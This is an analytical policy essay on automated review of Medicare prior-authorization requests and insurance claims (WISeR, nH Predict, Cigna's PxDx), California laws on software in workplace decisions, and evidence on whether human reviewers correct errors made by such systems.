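Yaver (2026) observes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that within days of celebrating that pledge, the government announced it would introduce more prior authorization into traditional Medicare, which had used it sparingly. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different technology company reviewing requests in each state.

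The first year covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS chose services with published coverage rules and a history of suspected waste, and excluded emergencies and care that patients couldn't safely wait for. One argument for scrutiny is the rise in Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute, from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, which KFF found and Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites.

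A doctor can ask for approval beforehand or treat the patient and have the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays it. Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician. A formal appeal is harder, because she must first provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare reject it. Few patients could comfortably take that risk with an expensive implant.

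### How the vendors earn their money

CMS pays the vendors a share of the money Medicare saves on requests that never lead to a paid claim. The share can be as high as 20 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

Suppose Medicare has been paying an average of $5,000 for a procedure, and its older contractors already refused 3 percent of such claims. CMS subtracts that 3 percent, so it counts each refusal that stands as a saving of $4,850. A vendor with a 20 percent share earns $970 for that refusal and nothing for an approval. Critics are right that these terms reward vendors for denying care.

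Medicare lets vendors keep the reward only for refusals that are not overturned. CMS holds back the payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits the request, and takes it back if the doctor wins an appeal. It also audits decisions, lowers payments to vendors with poor quality scores and can remove a vendor from the program. According to a question-and-answer sheet, apparently from Medicare, on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, vendors will also face financial penalties for inappropriate denials.

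Taking back the vendor's payment is a good deterrent when doctors contest wrongful refusals. If the doctor gives up or the patient chooses another treatment, the vendor keeps the $970 whether or not the refusal was right. The quality penalty looks too small to deter wrongful refusals that go uncontested. It is 5 to 10 percent of payments, according to records that EFF obtained by suing CMS. At the full 10 percent, the vendor's income per refusal falls from $970 to $873, so it could recover the whole penalty by issuing about 11 percent more refusals that stand. This estimate leaves out the cost of clinicians' time and the threat of removal from the program. That threat may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty, but only if CMS is willing to use it.

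CMS intervened early. Between January and March it sent letters to four of the six vendors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (2026). It also demanded a corrective action plan from Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Either it received an unusual number of unjustified requests, or it applied too strict a standard, or doctors hadn't yet learned what to send. An independent audit of a random sample of the requests could show which.

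### What the first results can show

In October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects, in the medical journal JAMA. They compared how the use of services changed from 2024–2025 to the first half of 2026 in the six WISeR states and in the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 percent relative to the other states, and the other services that required approval fell by 19.5 percent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't require approval, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall.

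Nobody yet knows whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, as Neprash stresses. The timing offers a small clue. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, relaying the University of Minnesota's summary, reports that the gap for injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second. If the program had mainly stopped injections that patients didn't need, we would expect the gap to last. Backlogs and unfamiliar forms could explain a large early drop that faded. For the other services, though, the gap barely changed, from 21 percent to 18.

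The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because CMS introduced prior authorization and the technology companies at the same time in the same six states. To learn what the software contributed, CMS would need to compare it with ordinary human review of the same services, perhaps by randomly assigning requests to one or the other. This is a serious omission because the program's stated purposes include testing the speed and accuracy of technology-assisted decisions.

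### How software that can only approve still does harm

Delay is the simplest way to withhold care without having the software refuse it. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each day, the software approves 600 within seconds, and the vendor's clinicians can handle 300 of the remaining 400. The queue grows by 100 a day, so after two weeks 1,400 patients are waiting, though the software has refused none of them. The vendor can truthfully report that its typical decision takes seconds, because most of its decisions do.

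Something like this queue formed in WISeR's first months, though the public records don't show how much of it the software caused. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to status reports EFF obtained. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get a single back injection. Before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, had told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. That would have spared patients wrongful refusals but given Medicare no review. Yet by March, doctors dealing with Innovaccer were complaining of waits of several weeks.

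Delay can also affect doctors who don't ask for approval before treatment, because their claims go through review afterward. Bair warns that if payment becomes slow or unpredictable, practices may ask patients for deposits or stop offering the service. Those patients would lose access, but no count of denials would include them.

A less obvious harm comes from the requests that the software leaves for people to decide. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, quotes Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, as claiming that its technology is "never used to deny care". It also reports that only about 62 percent of Texas requests were approved on the first try. Both can be true because clinicians can deny requests the software doesn't approve, but the software still determines which patients face a clinician who might deny them care.

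Suppose a city hospital and a rural clinic each send 100 justified requests. The software approves 90 of the hospital's because its electronic records are thorough, but only 60 of the clinic's because its notes are brief. If clinicians review the rest and wrongly refuse one in ten, the hospital's patients suffer one wrongful refusal and the clinic's patients four. Separate audits of the clinicians and the software would miss this difference, because the clinicians treated both groups identically and the software never refused anyone. Only a test of the whole process, from request to final decision, would reveal it.

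A vendor can also affect the number of refusals without changing the rules for refusing. If it raises the software's threshold for approval, more requests go to people who can refuse them, and in WISeR the vendor earns money from each refusal that stands. Regulators would need to know what the threshold was and when the vendor changed it.

The clinicians may also judge a request differently because they know the software did not approve it. That is one possible reason UnitedHealthcare's reviewers denied more requests in a test of a similar system. An organization can check for this by mixing some requests that the software would have approved into the clinicians' queue, without labeling them. If the clinicians approve those requests much less often when they know the software did not approve the rest of the queue than when they don't, that knowledge is influencing their decisions.

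Cheaper review could also lead insurers to require approval for more kinds of care. Executives at nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money, KFF Health News reports. CMS limited WISeR's first year to services for which a delay is rarely dangerous, and the official in charge said in June that it wasn't considering changes to the list. But in a June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF, CMS considered adding cancer treatment and air ambulances in later years. A 72-hour limit that is tolerable for a knee operation would be far too slow for a patient who needs an air ambulance.

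## The case that existing law is enough

Many employers and software companies, and some officials, think existing law is adequate without new requirements for audits, published error rates or compulsory review by doctors. An insurer that refuses care it owes, or an employer that lays people off because of their race, breaks the law whether a person or a model made the choice. On this view, a special rule for software makes decisions slower and more expensive without making the company any more responsible for them.

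Business groups made this case in California when they opposed two bills on automated decisions about workers, SB 7 in 2025 and SB 947 in 2026, and a third, SB 951, on layoffs caused by AI. Health insurers have less reason to oppose human review in principle, since their trade association has pledged that medical professionals will review every clinical refusal. They may still object to a law that specifies the reviewer's specialty or adds penalties. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists two associations of property insurers among that bill's opponents, presumably as employers. It also lists the state's hospital association, whose members have to contest insurers' refusals of care.

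### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next

California's SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required them to notify workers before using it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he agreed that unregulated software can harm workers but objected that the bill required notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and did not directly address misuse.

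The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby, had made the same complaint in *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), a letter asking for the veto. Its coalition argued that simple scheduling software would trigger a notice, and that workers would receive too many notices for any to be useful. The coalition accepted that notices might make sense for dismissals and discipline with little or no human involvement. State senator Choi complained in a letter, *Veto Request* (2025), that the bill covered decisions in which a person was already taking part.

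Newsom also disliked a ban on using customer ratings as the main input to a system, because he thought ratings could help employers reward good work. Finally, California's privacy agency was about to regulate automated decisions, and he wanted to see how well its rules worked before adding more.

Legislators removed the advance notices and the limit on customer ratings from SB 947. Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. But legislators didn't wait for the privacy rules, which employers don't have to follow until January 2027. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted Newsom's first two objections but not the one about waiting. His signature suggests that he objected more to SB 7's breadth than to human review.

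### Who pays for a bad decision

The basic argument is that a company is responsible for its decisions whatever tools it uses. *SB 947 (McNerney) Employment* (2026), a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, cites California's civil rights regulations. Since October 2025, these have barred employers from using automated decision systems that discriminate, even if another company built them. Medicare likewise expects private plans to ensure that their software follows its coverage rules.

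A company that pays for its mistakes has a reason to find out whether doctors, software or a combination of the two makes the fewest, so legislators don't have to guess. A compulsory signature could even weaken that incentive if the company can cite the signature as proof that it took care.

This argument depends on wrongful decisions costing the company more than they save. Suppose each wrongful refusal saves an insurer $1,000, and one patient in 20 challenges the refusal and recovers $5,000. Twenty refusals then save $20,000 and cost $5,000, so the insurer has no financial reason to improve.

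Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the labor federation that sponsored SB 947, thinks employers escape this way. In a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, she says they are "taking no responsibility" for what their software decides. Her coalition cites a survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it decide without human input. That would be 12 percent of all managers, though the survey doesn't show how many of their decisions were unlawful. Supporters of tested safeguards reply instead that a model's errors are hard to prove if the insurer never measured them.

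### What the law already forbids

Existing law covers more kinds of mistake in insurance than in employment. An insurer owes its members the covered care they need, so refusing it by mistake is still a breach. US employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, or for no reason. If our manufacturer's ranking model mixes up two machinists' attendance records and the wrong one loses his job, discrimination law probably gives him no claim. The argument that existing law is enough is therefore weakest for layoffs, although in California employers have made it more fully than anyone else.

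The Business Software Alliance answers part of this by pointing to the privacy agency's regulations, which apply when software replaces human decision-making in matters such as hiring and dismissal. The employer must then tell workers beforehand how it will use the software's output, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can change the decision.

An employer avoids these duties if a person is genuinely involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. A manager who approved a list of names without opening a file would not meet this standard. So the rules that the alliance calls sufficient already contain a fairly demanding test of human review.

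SB 947 also covers employers who rely primarily on software but keep a person involved. The agency had considered a similar definition, which included software whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. It chose the narrower definition even after critics warned that employers would keep reviewers in name only. The alliance argues that legislators should not reopen that choice before anyone has seen the results, and that nobody has defined when reliance becomes "primary".

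Whether the narrower rule is adequate depends on how well qualifying reviewers catch errors, because the privacy regulations give no notice or appeal to a worker whose case has had such a review. Advocates of compulsory human decisions would answer that the reviewer should at least have to find independent support for the software's conclusion, as SB 947 requires. The argument for relying on existing privacy regulations also doesn't apply in states that have none.

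CalChamber's coalition also wanted SB 951 to wait until the state finished a review of its layoff-notice law, which Newsom had ordered in May 2026. Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* (2026) had noted that the bill could overtake the review, and it did. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) gives September 30 as the date the bill became law.

### Delay and expense

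CalChamber's letter describes a small company whose software detects an IT contractor interfering with customers' accounts. The coalition wrote that SB 7 would have required the company to complete an investigation before ending the contract. This is a reasonable worry about misconduct, although the company could presumably block the contractor's access during the investigation. It hardly applies to layoffs, because an employer planning 400 dismissals has time to check the list. California already requires 60 days' notice when an employer with at least 75 staff lays off 50 or more people within 30 days.

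CalChamber (2025) reported that an analysis for one of its affiliates put the cost of SB 7 at between $524 million and more than $1 billion a year. The analysts assumed that 2 percent of workers would ask to see the data that automated systems had used about them. Answering those requests therefore seems to account for at least a large part of the estimate, which is not for human review alone. The estimate also cannot be applied to SB 947, which gives workers a narrower right to their data.

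The objection to data requests is also hard to reconcile with the argument from liability. If the law is to hold employers responsible, as they say it will, a dismissed worker who suspects discrimination has to be able to find out what the system recorded about her and how it scored her. The civil rights regulations help by making employers keep the data for four years, but that requirement doesn't give her access to it before she sues.

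In health insurance, human review adds proportionally more to the cost of small claims than large ones. If a physician whose time costs $160 an hour spends 15 minutes on a refusal, the review adds $40. That is 0.25% of the price of a $16,000 nursing-home stay but two-thirds of the price of a $60 blood test. Insurers would pass some of that cost on in premiums. When Newsom vetoed SB 418, he similarly argued that the bill would raise premiums. SB 418 didn't concern AI, and it would have removed the insurer's check on some hormone prescriptions by barring utilization review, whereas a human-review rule keeps the check and makes it more expensive.

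The cost argument depends on how the cost of each review compares with the harm it prevents, and the business groups' figures don't include that comparison. Most of the health insurance laws let software approve requests immediately, so the extra time falls on requests the insurer might refuse. Patients whose requests deserve approval can still face delays, as happened in Medicare's pilot, if the company employs too few reviewers.

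### Many rules for one decision

The Business Software Alliance counted four sets of rules that might apply to one dismissal in California: the civil rights regulations, the privacy regulations, SB 947, and AB 1018, a broader bill also before the legislature at the time. Each had its own definition of covered software and its own standard for human involvement. The June 2026 version of SB 947 would also have let cities and counties adopt stronger protections.

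A national insurer can make the same complaint about differences between states. Washington, Arizona and Iowa already have different rules on who may refuse a treatment, so the insurer needs software that applies the right rule in each state and staff who meet it.

The burden of complying with different state laws depends on whether they conflict or only differ in strictness. An insurer could meet most of the requirements about reviewers by having a suitably specialized physician read the record and form her own view for every refusal. That would be expensive but possible. Following the strictest state works less well for notices and reports to regulators. Supporters of the state laws can reply that an equally protective national standard would also remove the burden, while advocates of testing would want regulators to agree at least on what companies measure. The Trump administration's proposal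 to override "cumbersome" state AI laws would not necessarily replace them with equivalent protections.

### The people whom the rules would protect

Managers have favorites, and some rate more harshly than others. If one manager rates everyone highly and another, with equally good staff, rarely gives top marks, a layoff list that merges their scores will put the second manager's staff at greater risk. Software could adjust for the difference. It could also apply coverage rules the same way at 4 p.m. on Friday as on Monday morning. If software would make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, a law that keeps those people in charge would lead to more mistakes.

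CalChamber's coalition says that SB 947 will make it harder to develop tools that "can help combat bias in decision making", but it offers no data on how biased managers are or how much the tools help. The Assembly committee's example of biased software is the hiring system that Amazon abandoned in 2015 because it excluded women. The system had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The example supports caution about software, but it also gives some support to the business groups' point about human bias, because the software had learned from a workforce that people had hired.

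I think the complaint is fairer when it is aimed at how SB 947 treats two kinds of evidence. The act requires an employer who relies mainly on a software score to find independent support before dismissing someone, but it places no such duty on an employer who relies on a supervisor's hunch. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, made a similar objection to SB 951. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) quotes its complaint that employers would owe extra duties for layoffs caused by AI but not for equally large layoffs caused by a fall in sales.

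The group also argued that nobody could show that AI alone had caused a layoff. Employers in New York had filed more than 160 notices of mass layoffs since the state began asking about AI, and attributed none of the layoffs solely to AI. The committee accepted the point and proposed widening the bill to cover layoffs caused "in substantial part" by AI.

Comparing bias in software with bias in people requires error rates for both on the same decisions. Advocates of human review can reply that a faulty model can do more harm than an unfair supervisor, because it can repeat its error across the whole company rather than in one team. Advocates of testing agree that people are far from perfect, so they want someone to measure the error rates of both people and software.

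### Agreement with the case for testing

Those who think existing law is enough and those who want tested safeguards both doubt that a compulsory signature protects anyone. Both want rules to focus on consequential decisions and leave scheduling software alone. California's civil rights regulations even give employers some reason to test for bias, because efforts to detect it can count as evidence when a worker sues.

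Business groups also recommend keeping people involved. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, opposed SB 947 while urging employers to pair AI with "human intelligence". Business groups disagree with the Stanford researchers, who want mandatory reporting to regulators, about who should decide how much checking is enough. If companies are governed only by existing law, one may test its software because it fears a lawsuit, or skip the tests to save money because it thinks a lawsuit is unlikely, and outsiders might never learn which it did.

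### The facts that divide all three positions

Four disputed facts, or cruxes, do most to separate the three positions.

The case for requiring a human reviewer is much stronger if doctors or managers who see the software's recommendation usually notice when it is wrong. If they usually agree with it, the requirement protects few people, and so does California's exemption for employers who have a qualified reviewer.

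Existing law could still be enough if insurers wrongly refuse a fair number of claims, as long as patients contest those refusals and win in time. If most patients give up, the case for existing law is much weaker. Any test based on overturn rates also becomes unreliable, because those rates cover only the refusals that patients appealed.

Audits and lawsuits may catch an improper instruction after it has caused harm, but a pharmacist who refuses to leave an unfavorable trial out of a review prevents the harm. An organization that replaces her with an AI agent keeps this safeguard only if the agent would also refuse. Otherwise, someone with the authority to refuse has to remain in the process.

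Liability under existing law gives insurers and employers good reason to build safeguards if patients and workers can obtain the records, prove the error and recover more than the company saved. But careless automation may be cheaper if the company can blame its vendor, or if hardly anyone can afford to sue.

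## Does human review of a denial correct errors?

In two well-documented disputes over software and insurance denials, licensed doctors made the final decision before a patient lost coverage. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of UnitedHealthcare, used the nH Predict algorithm to help plan nursing-home stays. Cigna used a matching list called PxDx to refuse payment for tests and procedures. Both companies could have satisfied a rule that required only a doctor's decision, at least on paper. The two cases therefore help show what a doctor's involvement adds, but they don't provide error rates with and without human review. A set of fraud findings by Michigan's unemployment agency comes closer to providing that comparison.

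### How nH Predict reached the reviewers

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients and families suing UnitedHealth say nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million people. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the model's outputs include the expected length of the stay, the patient's likely progress, the risk of a return to hospital and the help she will need at home.

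The company describes nH Predict as a planning tool that gives staff time to arrange home care or order safety equipment, and a forecast is useful for that. But the forecast is based on how long similar patients stayed, and some of them may have left because their insurer stopped paying. It therefore doesn't necessarily show how long a patient needs to stay.

At naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs these reviews, a care coordinator (a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist) follows each patient. On certain dates the coordinator collects records from the nursing home, then either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny care. According to UnitedHealth, only medical directors do, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

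The prediction enters the process earlier, because coordinators use it to help choose the review dates. Two patients might be recovering equally well but have predicted stays of 14 and 21 days. If their coordinators schedule the decisive review two days before the predicted end, the first patient could lose coverage a week before anyone asks whether the second still needs care. The medical director may never have seen either prediction. UnitedHealth says coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgement. This would limit the effect if they often depart from the suggested dates.

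The tool's role in admissions is less clear. UnitedHealth says coordinators haven't used it in any aspect of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests some did before then. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a company presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

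### What staff were reportedly told

STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, according to a summary by Healthcare Finance News. The plaintiffs rely on STAT's reporting and add their most serious allegation, that the company disciplined and dismissed coordinators who departed from the projections, even when a patient needed more care.

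For the patient whose projected stay was 16.6 days, a one percent margin comes to about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, coordinators would have had practically no discretion. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could have given one person five extra days only by taking five days from others. She would then have had a reason unrelated to a patient to end that patient's stay.

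UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit. But a target for coordinators could increase denials even if every medical director ignored the algorithm, because a coordinator who needed shorter stays could refer patients to the medical director sooner and more often. In that case, both sides' accounts of who made the denials could be true.

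UnitedHealth's filing describes how coordinators use nH Predict but doesn't address the alleged target. Pay and disciplinary records could show whether the target existed. When the plaintiffs requested them, the company objected that they were irrelevant to a dispute over whether it had broken its contract. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

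naviHealth reports having about 1,960 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, or 16 coordinators for each director. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have half an hour for each case. At four cases a day from each coordinator, the director would have seven and a half minutes. The number of referrals matters at least as much as the number of doctors, so an insurer can't show that its reviews are thorough by reporting only how many doctors it has.

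### The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials

The subcommittee's figures cover requests for post-acute care, which means admission to nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7 percent of these requests in 2019, 10.9 percent in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. But the company's refusal rate for all kinds of care barely changed over the same period, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

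The subcommittee's majority staff, who wrote the report for Senator Richard Blumenthal, link the increase to automation because of its timing. UnitedHealthcare was adopting software to speed up its reviews in 2021, and naviHealth first managed nursing facility admissions for a full year in 2022. But the staff don't claim that nH Predict caused the increase. They call the data troubling "regardless of whether the decisions" came from predictive technology or from people. The test mentioned earlier, in which reviewers denied more requests, involved a different model.

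The figures are also weak evidence in the main dispute about nH Predict. They count refusals to admit patients, whereas the alleged 1 percent target concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. Refusals also rose for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for either. UnitedHealthcare had used naviHealth for some work since July 2019, so the tool wasn't new when the rate jumped. Stricter managers or a new group of reviewers could have caused much of the increase.

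UnitedHealthcare would still have to explain why it refused so many more patients. The subcommittee found no sign that Medicare Advantage members needed less post-acute care than before. The company told the subcommittee that patients had come to prefer care at home, partly because of the pandemic. That preference could explain fewer requests for nursing facilities, but it less clearly explains why the company would refuse a larger share of them.

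### Batch denials at Cigna

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organization, described it using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a Cigna executive and former pediatrician, and his team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. When a doctor billed for a test, software compared the diagnosis on the claim with the list. Cigna says it automatically approved claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Claims that didn't match went to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

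These documents are the source of the 1.2-second average for more than 300,000 denials in two months. Three medical directors accounted for at least 264,000 of the denials. One of them accounted for 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average.

The table shows what longer reviews would have required, assuming a doctor works 340 hours in two months and costs $160 an hour, the illustrative rate used earlier for a 15-minute review.

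| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed | Cost per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 | $0.05 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 15 | $2.67 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 74 | $13.33 |
| 15 minutes | 75,000 hours | 221 | $40.00 |

Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would be inefficient and would require many more medical directors. The table supports his point about hiring, but the expense looks modest compared with what Cigna saved. In 2014 the company was paying for every test for nerve damage without review, and it considered adding the test to the list. It estimated that PxDx would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Five minutes of a doctor's time would have cost a tenth of that.

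Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with screening by a nurse and review by a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. A doctor who read the files would presumably also approve some of the claims, which would further reduce the savings from denials. For small claims, an insurer may well have to choose between paying without review, as Cigna had been doing, and denying without review.

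Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx speeds up payment to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures, and that media reports had misrepresented it. When ProPublica asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called this "incorrect" but declined to explain. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, it said that the review happens after treatment, so no one is denied care. It added that most patients pay nothing extra when PxDx denies a claim, and that the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

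As Cigna points out, PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense. An insurer can use a fixed list to deny 300,000 claims without any machine learning, so laws that apply only to AI might not cover PxDx. PxDx also doesn't prevent treatment in advance, as refusing a nursing-home admission does. But Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, received a $350 bill for a blood test that PxDx had rejected, and a patient with less money might skip the next test.

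### Fraud findings with and without an investigator

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system made some fraud findings on its own and flagged other cases as suspicious, which the agency then referred to an investigator. The agency later reviewed findings from both groups, except those that people had already appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

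| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Investigator, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

News reports often give a higher error rate for the computer than the table does, which uses the state's final figures for the two groups. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put the rate at 93 percent, based on an early batch of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 errors in 22,427 cases.

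The two groups probably differed from the start, so investigators may not be the reason the error rate was about half as high in the second group. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that staff had also been in contact with the claimants in the second group. People who never answered the agency's letters may therefore have ended up mainly in the first group, where nobody heard their side. If people wrongly accused by an investigator were more likely to appeal, excluding appeals would also make the investigators look better than they were.

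The figures may also understate what investigators achieved, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and so left out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose the computer sends investigators 1,000 cases, of which 850 are mistaken, the same share as in the first group. Suppose also that the investigators penalize all 150 people who did commit fraud. For 44 percent of their penalties to be wrong, they must also have penalized about 118 people by mistake and cleared the other 732, or 86 percent of the computer's errors. But the published percentages are also consistent with investigators correcting almost nothing, if the cases they received contained far fewer errors to begin with.

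Even on the favorable reading, nearly half the people whom investigators penalized and who didn't appeal had the finding reversed later. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had by then reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings that involved staff. It made 72 percent of those reversals because it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

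Suppose a cook earns $6,000 in January, loses her job at the end of the month and claims benefits through March. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. A computer divides this by 13 weeks and gets about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while claiming benefits. An investigator who uses the same formula will confirm the computer's error, even if he does the sum carefully. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging earnings this way.

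A reversal didn't always mean the person was innocent. The agency reversed wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to obtain, so it reversed some findings because it couldn't prove them. Across both groups, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Nobody tried to judge intent in the first group, and investigators often misjudged it in the second, even though people are supposed to be better than software at this task.

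Another 15 percent of the reversals in the staff group came after the agency reached a claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 percent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the agency's files. Reviewing only the original evidence would have corrected few of these decisions, because the agency had to call the claimant or check the mail.

### When the reviewer sees the computer's answer first

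A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim forms no judgement that a computer could influence. Automation bias is a problem for reviewers who do read the file, because it also occurs when people have the evidence in front of them. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which people assessed mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The experimenters supplied ratings that supposedly came from AI, and these affected the readers' performance even when the ratings were wrong.

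The experiment shows that expertise and access to the evidence don't necessarily protect a reviewer from a bad suggestion. It doesn't measure how often an insurance doctor would accept one. Her employer may save money if she accepts a recommended denial, and she may have less time than a radiologist. Both would probably make her more likely to accept a bad suggestion. But she may also know that the software often misses a particular complication, and look for it.

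Software can also mislead a reviewer by hiding its own uncertainty. Humpherys and Jones give a hypothetical patient with chest pain. The model puts the probability of acid reflux at 52 percent, muscle pain at 18, a heart attack or similar emergency at 18, a blood clot in the lung at 8 and a torn aorta at 4. Suppose the chance of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 0.1 percent for either of the first two conditions, 15 percent for the third, 10 for the fourth and 50 for the last. To find the patient's overall risk, multiply each diagnosis's probability by its danger and add the results. Reflux and muscle pain are equally dangerous, so we can count them together at 70 percent:

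70% × 0.1% + 18% × 15% + 8% × 10% + 4% × 50% = 5.57%

If the software reports only the most likely diagnosis, reflux, a reviewer who looks up the danger of reflux will find a risk of 0.1 percent, but this patient's risk is more than 50 times that. She may refuse an urgent scan because people with reflux don't need one. The software correctly named the most likely condition, so a test of whether it picks the right diagnosis would count this case as a success.

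Humpherys and Jones point out that the calculation holds only if the model's probabilities are right and each condition is about as dangerous for this patient as for others who have it. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Doctors order many tests because they don't yet know the diagnosis, so a rule that covers a test only when the diagnosis already justifies it can deny tests to the patients who most need a diagnosis. Van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the blood test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency.

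### How far reviewers agree with each other

After two of the insurer's doctors had refused the claim, Van Terheyden took the case to external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary. One case can't establish how often an outside doctor overturns two refusals, but it shows that a second opinion is worth little if the second doctor starts from the same mistaken premise as the first.

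An earlier federal audit found a similar problem on a larger scale. As the subcommittee recounts, the health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Post-acute care was among the areas where such refusals were most likely. Insurers often said patients could manage with cheaper care, such as home visits, but the auditors disagreed. These disagreements were about patients' needs, so better record-keeping alone wouldn't prevent them.

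The percentage of requests on which reviewers agree can overstate their consistency, because they approve most requests and so often agree by chance. If two reviewers each refuse 10 percent of requests at random, they will both approve 81 percent and both refuse 1 percent, which means they agree 82 percent of the time. If an insurer's reviewers refused requests at the same rate and agreed on 85 percent of them, they would be only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This fraction, about 0.17 here, is called Cohen's kappa, and it is a far better guide to consistency than the raw percentage.

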